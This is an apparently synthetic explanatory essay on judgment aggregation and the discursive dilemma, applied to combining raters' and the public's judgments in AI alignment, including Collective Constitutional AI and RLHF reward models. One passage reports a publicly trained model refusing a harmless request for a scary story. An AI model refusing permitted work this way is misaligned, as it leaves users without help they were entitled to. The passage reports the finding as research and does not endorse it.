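# The discursive dilemma and judgment aggregation in aligning AI to collective values

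## How majority votes on linked questions can contradict each other

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to several questions into one set of answers. The usual method is a majority vote on each question. This works well for a single question, but when questions are logically linked, the majority's answers can contradict one another even though each member's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Courts, committees and governments face it, and so do AI developers who want a model to act on many people's values, because they must combine those people's judgments into one set of instructions.

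The standard example is a civil case before three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's conduct breached it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the law correctly to his or her own findings. But the defendant wins if the court counts the judges' votes on liability, and loses if it counts their votes on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, then applies the law to the results.

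The American legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager brought the problem to light in *Unpacking the Court* (1986). They described a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. One judge would reverse the conviction because of the confession, another because of the jury, and the third would affirm it. If the panel votes on each ground separately, it upholds the conviction by two to one on each, though two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result was unfair but saw some merit in it, because agreement on the reasons for reversal helps courts treat similar cases alike. The contract case came later, and in *The One and the Many* (1993) they argued that neither way of counting votes is always better. They proposed that judges facing what they called the "doctrinal paradox" should discuss which method suits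 the case and then hold a "metavote" on the method.

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, found the same choice in deliberative democracy, the ideal that groups should decide by reasoning together. If everyone agrees that a conclusion holds exactly when certain premises do, members could debate the premises and then each vote on the conclusion, or they could vote on the premises and let the results determine the group's conclusion. The ideal does not specify which they should do.

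List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, then widened the question from a court's choice between two procedures to any group that decides every question by majority vote. In one of their examples, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three workers reject the sacrifice. The same problem can arise when the votes are months apart. A party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending has limited what it can consistently say in September about the rest of the budget. A group that follows the majority on every question risks contradicting itself, and to keep its judgments consistent it must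 be willing to overrule a majority on at least one question.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004) pointed out in *The Many as One* that a group cannot resolve the hard cases by reasoning as a sensible person would. When its vote on the reasons conflicts with its vote on the outcome, it cannot follow both, and the comparison with a single person gives no ground for preferring either.

Most later writers treat the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma as the same problem, but Mongin (2012) argues in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* that they differ. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods, and it makes sense only if some questions are premises and another is the conclusion. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the group's whole set of judgments, and it does not require this division. List and Pettit move from the first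 to the second by treating the legal doctrine as one more proposition for the judges to accept or reject. Mongin doubts that judges should vote on a court's doctrine at all, or even that it is a proposition rather than a rule or command. The distinction affects which theorems apply, as explained below.

### The same votes in an AI case

Developers often train a model with the help of raters, people who judge how it should respond. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to polish a speech that contains a doubtful claim about history. Three raters agree that the assistant should correct the claim if and only if it is false and a mistake on this point would matter to the user. The second condition can hold even if the claim is true.

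| | Is the statement false? | Does the error matter? | Should the assistant correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer who trained the assistant on all three majority verdicts would teach it that the statement is false, that the error matters and that it should keep quiet. No rater holds that combination of views, and it violates the one principle they all agree on.

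### The impossibility theorem of 2002

List and Pettit proved that a large family of voting rules cannot avoid this problem. Their proof needs a few definitions. The *agenda* is the set of propositions the group must judge, along with their negations. A *judgment set* is the set of propositions on the agenda that one person or the group accepts. Under *propositionwise majority voting*, the rule that has just failed, the group considers each proposition separately and accepts it if and only if most members accept it. Judgments here are all or nothing, and combining degrees of confidence is a different task.

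A judgment set is

- *complete* if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either the proposition or its negation;
- *consistent* if it never contains both a proposition and its negation;
- *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from those already in it.

This is a weak notion of consistency. Someone who accepts "P", "if P then Q" and "not-Q" would satisfy it, because none of the three is the negation of another. Together with deductive closure, though, it also rules out such contradictions.

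List and Pettit then set three conditions on the rule that turns members' judgment sets into the group's:

- *Universal domain*: the rule must work for every possible combination of members' judgment sets, provided that each of these is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: if members swap judgment sets with one another, the group's judgment set stays the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on members' answers to it, in the same way for every proposition.

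The theorem applies to any group of two or more members whose agenda includes two distinct atomic propositions P and Q (propositions that contain no "and", "or" or "not"), their conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. For such a group, no rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set.

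The proof is a matter of counting. By systematicity, only the pattern of support for a proposition can affect the group's answer to it. By anonymity, it makes no difference which members supply the support. So two propositions with the same *number* of supporters must get the same answer. Now take three members who vote like the raters, with "P and Q" standing for "the assistant should correct the statement":

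| | P | Q | P and Q | not-(P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Member 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Member 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

P, Q and not-(P and Q) have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three, and either choice leads to a contradiction. If it accepts them, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, which contradicts not-(P and Q). If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. It must then also accept P, which follows from "P and Q" but which it has already rejected.

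The same argument applies to a larger odd group if we add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to not-(P and Q), so the three propositions still have equal support. Even groups are easier because the members can split equally over "P and Q", giving it as many supporters as its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

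This argument does not depend on majority voting. It also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds support and to one that requires unanimity, which rejects all three propositions in the table and ends up in the second branch. The argument still holds if real people are less logical than these members. List and Pettit assumed ideal voters to make aggregation easier, and a rule that fails with ideal voters will not do better with voters who contradict themselves.

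Systematicity is the condition to doubt, because there is no obvious reason for a group to treat "the statement is false" exactly as it treats "the assistant should correct it". List and Pettit conceded that it is more controversial than the other conditions. Mongin thinks its only merit is technical convenience, and he sees the dilemma as a trilemma between responsiveness to members, rationality in the group and systematicity.

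### Later theorems

Researchers soon asked how much of the result holds under weaker assumptions, and for which agendas. List (2009) reviews their answers in *The theory of judgment aggregation*.

The simplest of them concerns majority voting itself and uses the idea of a *minimally inconsistent set*, a set of propositions that cannot all be true but could be if any one were dropped. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" form such a set, given the law. Propositionwise majority voting is guaranteed to avoid contradiction if and only if no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members. Two propositions that each win a majority cannot contradict each other, because any two majorities share at least one person, and that person is consistent and accepts both. With a set of three or more, a contradiction can arise if the group splits into equal thirds and each third rejects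 a different proposition and accepts the rest. Three of the propositions then have two-thirds support and any others have unanimous support, so the group accepts the whole inconsistent set.

The voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century has the same structure. Majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, and those three rankings form a minimally inconsistent set for anyone who ranks options in order. The economist Kenneth Arrow built his impossibility theorem about combining rankings on that paradox. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compared Arrow's theorem with the 2002 theorem and found that neither follows straightforwardly from the other, despite the similar structure.

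Other results weaken the conditions on the rule. Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that dropping anonymity while keeping the other conditions allows only dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed member. Systematicity can also be weakened to *independence*, which still makes the group's answer on a proposition depend only on members' answers to it, but allows a different rule for each proposition. Independence is useful in practice because, as List reports, only rules that have it can prevent members from getting their way by misreporting their views. Yet Dokow and Holzman, and separately Dietrich and List, proved that on richly connected agendas, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy universal domain and independence, always yield complete and consistent judgments, and adopt whatever judgment set all members share.

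The proof uses "winning coalitions", sets of members whose support for a proposition is enough to make the group accept it. Suppose that P and certain background propositions together entail Q. Suppose also that every member accepts the background propositions, a winning coalition for P accepts both P and Q, and everyone else rejects both. The group accepts P and the background propositions, so it must also accept Q, which only the coalition supports. The coalition is therefore winning for Q as well. If the agenda is richly connected, which roughly means that chains of such entailments lead from every proposition to every other, the same coalitions win for every proposition.

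The next step repeats the discursive dilemma. If one winning coalition accepts P and another accepts Q, only the members who belong to both accept "P and Q". The group must still accept it, so the overlap of two winning coalitions must also be a winning coalition. Applying this repeatedly shows that some member belongs to every winning coalition. That member is a dictator, because every coalition that includes them wins. If one lost, the people outside it would form a winning coalition without the dictator, which is impossible.

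The contract case escapes this result. Suppose the court accepts each of "valid contract", "breach" and "liable" only when all three judges accept it, and otherwise accepts the negation. Its judgments will always be complete and consistent, no judge is a dictator, and independence holds. The rule breaks systematicity because it treats a proposition differently from its negation. It is also unattractive, because on the votes above the court would find that there was no valid contract and no breach, even though a majority accepted each.

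Even this escape works only if the judges don't vote on the legal doctrine itself. If they may also vote on whether liability requires exactly a contract and a breach, new entailments appear. Someone who rejects both the doctrine and the contract must accept liability, because without a contract the doctrine is false only if the defendant is liable anyway. Someone who accepts both the doctrine and liability must accept the contract. A chain of entailments now runs from "no contract" to "contract", so the agenda becomes richly connected and only dictatorships remain. Mongin was therefore right that the status of the doctrine matters. For the raters, it likewise matters whether the developer fixes the principle about corrections in advance or lets them vote on it too.

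### Which condition to give up

A group that has to reach judgments must drop at least one of the theorem's conditions.

| Condition dropped | What the group can do | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Use majority voting where members' views line up | No guarantee for other patterns of opinion |
| Anonymity | Let an authority decide | Members no longer count equally |
| Systematicity | Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or pick the consistent judgment set closest to members' own | The group may overrule a majority |
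| Completeness | Demand a supermajority, or vote on the conclusion alone | Some questions stay open |
| Consistency or deductive closure | Accept every majority verdict | The group's judgments cannot guide action |

List and Pettit dismiss the last row as too irrational to be of use to anyone. Dropping universal domain is more promising, because the troublesome patterns of votes may be rare in some groups. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified a condition under which they never occur, which he named *unidimensional alignment*. It holds if the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Here are five raters, placed from the most to the least willing to correct a user:

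| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Matters? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Correct it? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The supporters of any proposition form a block at one end of the row. A block of three or more must include Rater 3, who stands in the middle, and a block without Rater 3 has at most two people. The majority therefore agrees with Rater 3 on everything, and since Rater 3 is consistent, so is the majority. In an even-sized group, the majority accepts what both middle members accept, and only tied votes leave a question open. The three raters in the earlier example cannot be arranged in such a row, because the middle rater would have to share the majority's answers of yes, yes and no, and none of the three gave those answers.

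Two camps that disagree about everything are still perfectly aligned if each is united, but disagreement along several lines at once breaks alignment. List's review suggests that expert panels and societies with a firm left-right divide are more likely than large, varied electorates to avoid inconsistent majorities. Some theorists hope that discussion can bring a group's views into alignment. A developer who recruits raters because they differ in many ways has little reason to expect alignment among them. Alignment is not necessary for consistency, however, because majority voting stays consistent on many patterns of votes that lack it.

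Handing the decision to one authority always avoids contradiction, provided that person's own judgments are consistent. List and Pettit also consider a milder version, in which the authority steps in only when the members' votes contradict each other, and the members might keep a right of appeal. They see something like this in companies, where directors make sure that the company's positions are consistent and shareholders can revolt if they do it badly. A developer who lets raters vote and then settles the contradictions has the directors' power, but the raters, or the public they stand for, can challenge the developer's decisions only if the developer gives them a way to do so.

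## The case for voting on principles

A group that follows the *premise-based procedure* votes on the reasons for a decision and derives the decision from the results. In the contract case, this makes the defendant liable. List and Pettit showed that the procedure always gives consistent results if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible. It works for every pattern of votes and treats all members equally, but it does not satisfy systematicity. It can also leave a question undecided if the premises do not determine the answer.

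The main argument for voting on principles is that it lets a group give reasons for what it does. Suppose two of a court's three judges find a defendant not liable, but on different grounds, so the court announces only the verdict. A lower court with a similar case cannot tell whether to look for a flaw in the contract or for the absence of a breach. If the judges vote on each issue, the court has a position on each, which later courts can apply to new facts so that they treat like cases alike. The losing party also knows which finding to challenge. Some political theorists extend this point to governments, arguing that citizens can properly contest a policy only if the state commits itself to reasons for it.

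The argument carries over to AI because models face situations that nobody voted on. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares models to judges, who decide new cases by interpreting rules and precedents. The reasons judges state then guide later decisions. A developer cannot ask the public about every request, but the public could vote on principles, and a model could apply them to requests that nobody foresaw. Users could then check an answer against the published principles.

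### A court that followed its votes on the issues

Real courts seldom vote this way. According to *A Tale of Two Vote Switches*, a 2021 Texas Law Review article, US Supreme Court justices normally vote on the outcome of a case, and only a few academics have urged them to vote issue by issue. One justice did let the votes on the issues decide the outcome in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante, whom Arizona had convicted of murdering his stepdaughter, had confessed to a fellow prisoner, a paid FBI informant who had offered him protection from other inmates in return for the truth.

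The justices faced three questions. Had the informant coerced the confession? Can the use of a coerced confession at trial ever be a harmless error? If so, was it harmless here? Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and using it was either an error that can never be harmless or one that was harmful in this case.

| | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on own views? |
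|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | No |
| Majority | Yes (5–4) | Yes (5–4) | No (5–3) | No (5–4) |

Five justices held views that would have let the conviction stand, but the majority's answers to the three questions required a new trial. Kennedy saw no coercion, but he accepted the majority's finding of coercion and cast the fifth vote for a new trial. He wrote that he did so in the interests of "providing a clear mandate to the Arizona Supreme Court" in a capital case. His vote is an example of the argument from reasons, though it was his own choice and no rule of the court required it.

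Justice Thomas made a similar switch in *Borden v. United States* (2021), one of the cases in *A Tale of Two Vote Switches*. The question was whether reckless crimes count as violent felonies under a law that lengthens some sentences. Two clauses of the law might have covered them. Five justices thought the first did not, and eight thought the second could not, because the Court had already struck it down. Yet five justices thought one clause or the other covered reckless crimes. Thomas, the only one who relied on the second clause, voted that reckless crimes did not count because he feared that ruling the other way would confuse lower courts.

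The article argues that he need not have worried. In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), majorities rejected each of two constitutional grounds for applying the right to own a handgun against the states, and a different majority applied it anyway. Lower courts have followed that ruling easily in most cases, but they are divided over whether it protects non-citizens, whom only one of the two grounds would cover. A missing rationale therefore does little harm in routine cases and more in unusual ones, where an AI model most needs guidance. Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that the legal debate has produced no clear-cut solution.

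### Who chooses the premises, and in what order?

A group must agree on which propositions are the premises before it can use the procedure, and List and Pettit concede that nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise. Of the raters who must decide whether an assistant should correct a doubtful claim in a speech, one may ask first whether the error matters and then decide about the correction. Another may be sure that an assistant should not interrupt someone who only wants help with style, and infer that the error doesn't matter. The law usually settles which questions come first for judges, but the developer would have to do this for raters and would therefore gain some control over the result.

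A group can also agree on the premises and still disagree about how finely to divide them. The first clause in *Borden* concerned the use of force "against the person of another". Eight justices thought the words about using force include reckless acts, and only four thought the words about another person exclude them. Five justices held that the clause as a whole excludes reckless crimes, but a phrase-by-phrase vote would have produced no majority for that holding.

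The order of votes matters too when earlier decisions bind later ones. Suppose the court in the contract case takes a majority vote on each question in turn, unless its previous answers already settle the matter:

| Order of questions | First vote | Second vote | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
| Contract, liability, breach | Valid contract | Not liable | No breach |
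| Breach, liability, contract | Breach | Not liable | No valid contract |

The judges hold the same opinions in every row. Whoever sets the order can choose who wins and, if the defendant wins, the official reason.

A defender of premise-based voting can reply that the order should follow the reasoning, so that a court decides what happened before it decides what the defendant owes. The group can also fix the order before anyone knows how the members will vote, which makes it harder to rig the outcome of a particular case. Neither approach helps a group whose questions arrive over several years, like the political party that votes on taxes in January and defence in June.

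### Misreported premises

Members can also get the outcome they want by misreporting their views. Judge 2 believes there was a contract but no breach, and so wants the defendant to win. If the judges vote honestly on the premises, the defendant loses. But if Judge 2 denies that there was a contract, only Judge 1 still votes that there was one, and the defendant wins. Judge 3 could achieve the same result by denying the breach.

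Suppose that all three judges care only about the verdict. A judge who favours liability is safest accepting both premises, and a judge who opposes it is safest rejecting both. Each premise then gets as many votes as liability would get in a direct vote, so the two procedures give the same verdict. But the stated reasons become worthless, because the court would declare that there was no contract and no breach even though two of the three judges privately disagree with each finding.

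How serious this is depends on what the members want. Someone who cares about getting each finding right has no reason to lie about any of them. Judges must also defend their findings in written opinions, while members of the public who vote anonymously on an AI's principles do not have to defend their votes. But those voters would find it hard to work out which false answer about a broad principle would lead a model to behave as they wish.

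### A result that nobody wants

The case of the three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety guard is harder to answer. Premise-based voting commits them to the sacrifice although all three reject it, so a method that is supposed to reflect the members' judgments overrules a unanimous one.

The best reply is that the workers agree on the answer but not on the reasons. One thinks the danger is slight, another thinks the guard is useless, and the third thinks the cost is too high. On each of these points, the other two workers disagree. If each worker deferred to the other two where they disagreed, all three would support the sacrifice.

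This argument is persuasive about the danger and the guard, because those are matters of fact and two colleagues may well know better than one. It is much less persuasive about the cost. A worker who cannot afford to lose the money knows this better than anyone else, and being outvoted does not make the loss bearable. Premise-based voting is therefore easier to defend when the premises are factual than when they concern what each person can accept. Public votes about AI usually include many premises about what people can accept. A group could protect itself by asking its members to vote on the derived conclusion and reopening the premises if everyone rejects it, but it would then no longer be relying on the premises alone.

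### The first public vote on an AI's principles

An *AI constitution* is a written list of principles that developers use to train or steer a model. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked members of the public to help write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles that the public had chosen together.

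The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people submit statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those of others. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and the participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

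To choose among them, the researchers used a score called *group-aware consensus* (GAC). A clustering program sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, A and B. The score for a statement *s* is the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

If nobody in one group agrees with a statement, it scores 0, even if the other group is larger and unanimous. This keeps the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so that the two lists would be comparable. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the cut-off would have been lower, so it does not reflect a view about how much agreement a principle needs.

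After the researchers merged similar statements, 75 principles remained. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists them beside the company's own 58. About half the ideas overlap, but the public list puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models performed about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also matched Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think it did so because it declined to give an opinion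 more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. A vote on principles can therefore produce a model whose answers to particular questions are a little further from every group's opinions. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, so the evidence that the votes had their intended effect is indirect.

### Agreement by leaving questions open

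The participants voted on principles, but the researchers selected the winners in a way that resembles a different escape from the impossibility theorem, which is to give up completeness by requiring a supermajority. List and Pettit state that with *k* propositions, the group's judgments are certain to be consistent if each accepted proposition has the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so even if different people reject each one, at least one member accepts them all. Because that member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too. For 95 propositions, the threshold is 94/95, or 98.9%.

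The public constitution fell well short of this. A score of 0.723 could mean that everyone in one group and 72.3% of the other agreed, or that about 85% of each group agreed. Given the group sizes, the score implies that at least 82% of all participants agreed.

Huang and colleagues did not work out what this guarantees, but their formula implies that any six statements above the cut-off have at least one supporter in common. For each such statement, the percentage of group A that withheld support plus the percentage of group B that did is at most about 30. If a set of statements had no common supporter, the people who withheld support from at least one of them would make up 100% of each group, a total of 200. Six statements can account for only about 180 of that, while seven could reach 210 and so might have no common supporter.

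If the voters are consistent, any logical contradiction among the chosen statements must involve at least seven of them, with no conflict among any six or fewer. Such a contradiction is unlikely, but the calculation assumes that people who never saw a statement would have voted like the rest of their group. This is a large assumption, because each person voted on only about 34 of the 275 statements.

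A bigger limitation is that principles are rarely strict logical claims. "Be helpful" and "don't be scary" are compatible until a user asks for a frightening story. Huang and colleagues tested this by asking two models for a scary story about death. The model trained on the public constitution, which contains a principle in favour of helpfulness and another against being scary, declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's list told one. The participants had approved both principles, but their votes did not indicate which should take priority.

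The vote also left open whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. Two of the researchers' example statements took opposite sides on this question, and the researchers excluded both because neither had enough support across the two groups. The final constitution still includes principles to encourage the common good and to respect human autonomy, but it gives no guidance for when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently of the others and left the trade-offs to the model. They write that, in practice, such choices will need "much more human input and care".

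List and Pettit warned that a group that waits for broad agreement may be unable to get anything done. A deployed model cannot wait, because it must respond to each request, and a refusal is also a response. When the public leaves a question open, the model's training determines the answer by default.

### The missing rule for combining principles

In the contract case, the law specifies how the premises combine, but a list of principles usually comes with no such rule. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much difference the lack of a rule makes. They started with data in which people had picked the better of two AI responses. A language model proposed principles that might explain these choices, and then judged which response, if either, each principle favoured.

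The researchers held the principles fixed and combined them in several ways. In one, each principle counted as one vote and the response with more votes won. In another, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. The experiment tests how to turn an agreed list of principles into a decision. It does not test whether the earlier step, a public vote, works, because the votes come from principles rather than people.

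Across 18 configurations (three datasets and six sets of models), the model judge and the majority of principles picked the same response 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones, agreement rose to 78.4%, so more than a fifth of the decisions still depended on how the principles were combined. Even when two models agreed that a principle applied, they disagreed more than a quarter of the time about which response it favoured. Part of this disagreement was noise, since a single model disagreed with itself in about a fifth of such cases when rerun.

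These results give some support to a more open form of premise-based voting. With the improved principles, the simple majority predicted people's choices almost as well as the model judge did (64.6% against 65.5%). A developer could therefore publish a rule for combining principles that anyone can check, and lose little accuracy. The public could even vote on the rule, for instance by deciding which principles take priority. But priorities are linked propositions too, so majority votes on them can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. Majorities might rank helpfulness above caution, caution above liberty, and liberty above helpfulness.

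Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They propose showing participants concrete examples of what a model does and asking whether its behaviour is appropriate in each case.

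## The case for voting on particular outcomes

Huang and colleagues propose asking people about a model's behaviour in concrete cases, which is a vote on outcomes. A group that uses the *conclusion-based procedure* votes only on the conclusion and leaves the reasons to each voter. In the contract case, the defendant wins and the court makes no finding about the contract or the breach, so there are no other judgments that the verdict could contradict.

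In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), List calls the view behind voting on particular outcomes the "minimal liberal account" of collective decisions. People who disagree about reasons can often agree on what to do, and an official list of reasons may undo that agreement. Suppose three legislators want to protect a natural habitat, one for science, one for religion and one for the income from tourism. If they vote on each reason separately, every reason loses two to one, and a legislature that derived its decision from those votes would reject a policy that all its members support. An official declaration that the habitat is sacred could also offend an atheist who was happy to vote to protect it.

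Such cases need not be rare. Suppose any one of three reasons is enough to justify a policy, and each person independently accepts each reason with the same probability, somewhere between 0.21 and 0.5. List shows that as the group grows, it becomes almost certain that a majority supports the policy but no single reason has majority support.

The argument suits AI well. People can agree that an assistant should not invent a medical source even if they disagree about whether lying is wrong in itself or only because of its effects. They also do not have to decide whether honesty ranks above kindness in general. The drawback is that the developer has their verdicts but not their reasons, and must work out from those verdicts what the model should do in new cases.

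### RLHF as a vote on outcomes

Developers already collect verdicts of this kind through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps:

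1. The model produces two responses to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one, using criteria such as helpfulness that the developer supplies.
3. The developer fits a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a score, to many such choices. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a rater prefers response *y* to response *z* depend on the difference between their scores: P(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.
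4. The developer trains the model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Raters in this process choose between responses without giving reasons, which loosely resembles a conclusion-based vote. But a rater says only that one response is better than another, and both may be bad. In the basic version only one rater sees each prompt, so there is no vote to count, and the raters' conflicting judgments are combined only when the developer fits one reward model to all their choices. The reward model then scores responses to prompts that no rater saw, whereas a court's verdict settles only the case before it. The developer's criteria also supply some of the premises in advance.

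### Preferences as judgments

Judgment aggregation theory can still cover RLHF if we read "x is better than y" as a proposition that a rater accepts or rejects. Transitivity links these propositions logically, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

Suppose a user wants help with a speech that contains a doubtful claim. The assistant could correct the claim, flag it in a note, or polish the style and say nothing. Rater 1 ranks the options in that order. Rater 2 prefers the note, then saying nothing, then the correction. Rater 3 prefers saying nothing, then the correction, then the note.

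| | Correcting better than flagging? | Flagging better than silence? | Silence better than correcting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Condorcet's paradox is a discursive dilemma about rankings, because the majority's answers form a cycle. List reports that if every combination of opinions is equally likely, such a cycle among three options arises in about 9% of large groups. Voting on two premises conflicts with voting on their conclusion in about 25% of them.

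Independence also carries over to rankings, where it means that the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how members rank those two options. Conitzer and colleagues conclude from Arrow's theorem that a group must relax this condition to avoid dictators and vetoes.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Standard reward learning does relax it. Halpern and colleagues consider a developer who has unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. Under these conditions, the reward model ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. The best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Because the predicted rate rises with the reward model's score, responses that win more often get higher scores.

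Suppose three of five raters rank correcting first, flagging second and silence last, while the other two rank flagging first, silence second and correcting last. If the developer samples the three responses equally often, their win rates are:

| | Against correcting | Against flagging | Against silence | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flagging | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
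| Silence | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Flagging comes first, although three of the five raters prefer correcting. If the developer never samples silence, correcting wins. How the group ranks correcting and flagging therefore depends on whether silence is sampled, which violates independence.

In return, the ranking is always consistent, because it orders responses by numerical score. In the three-rater cycle, each response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score, which is consistent but gives the model no guidance.

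Developers sometimes collect several raters' choices on each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this, and that it replaces Borda with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the five-rater example, this apparent data cleaning changes the winner to correcting, which beats both alternatives. Borda tends to favour compromises that few people dislike, and its critics say this rewards blandness. Copeland ignores the size of each majority.

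The result also depends on which responses are sampled. If the developer samples four nearly identical corrections instead of one, and raters split evenly between them, each correction's Borda score becomes 54% and flagging's falls to 52%. Correcting now wins under Borda too, though no rater has changed their mind. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues treat this as a practical problem and propose giving less weight to responses with close neighbours.

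Real reward models also lack the freedom to set each score independently, which the Borda result assumes. One set of parameters determines every score, so a change that improves the fit in one place can worsen it elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues that, for a simple class of reward models, the fitted model can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. The theorem does not show that such failures are common.

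A consistent ranking for each prompt does not ensure that the model's answers across prompts fit any set of principles. If the developer turns the three original yes-or-no questions about correcting the speech into separate prompts, each has only two possible answers, so Borda and Copeland both reduce to a majority vote, and the reward model learns the same contradictory verdicts as before. Transitivity applies only among responses to the same prompt, and the training objective includes nothing like the raters' shared principle to connect one prompt to another.

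Some researchers avoid using a single score. A *maximal lottery* picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that raters would not, on average, prefer any other mix of responses. In the three-rater cycle, it gives each response a third of the time, and in the five-rater example, it always corrects the claim. This keeps real disagreement visible where a tied score would hide it, but users with the same request may get different answers, and the answers to different prompts can still conflict.

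### Which procedure finds the truth?

Some questions have a right answer whatever the group thinks, and a procedure for answering them should find it. The classic result is the *Condorcet jury theorem*. Suppose an odd number of people, at least three, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability *p*, where 0.5 < *p* < 1, and their judgments are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters and *p* = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

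Bovens and Rabinowicz applied the theorem to linked questions in *Democracy and Argument* and later in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006). Their example, a tenure decision that depends on both teaching and research, has the same structure as the contract case. Suppose each of the three judges is right on each premise with probability 0.7, and all judgments are independent.

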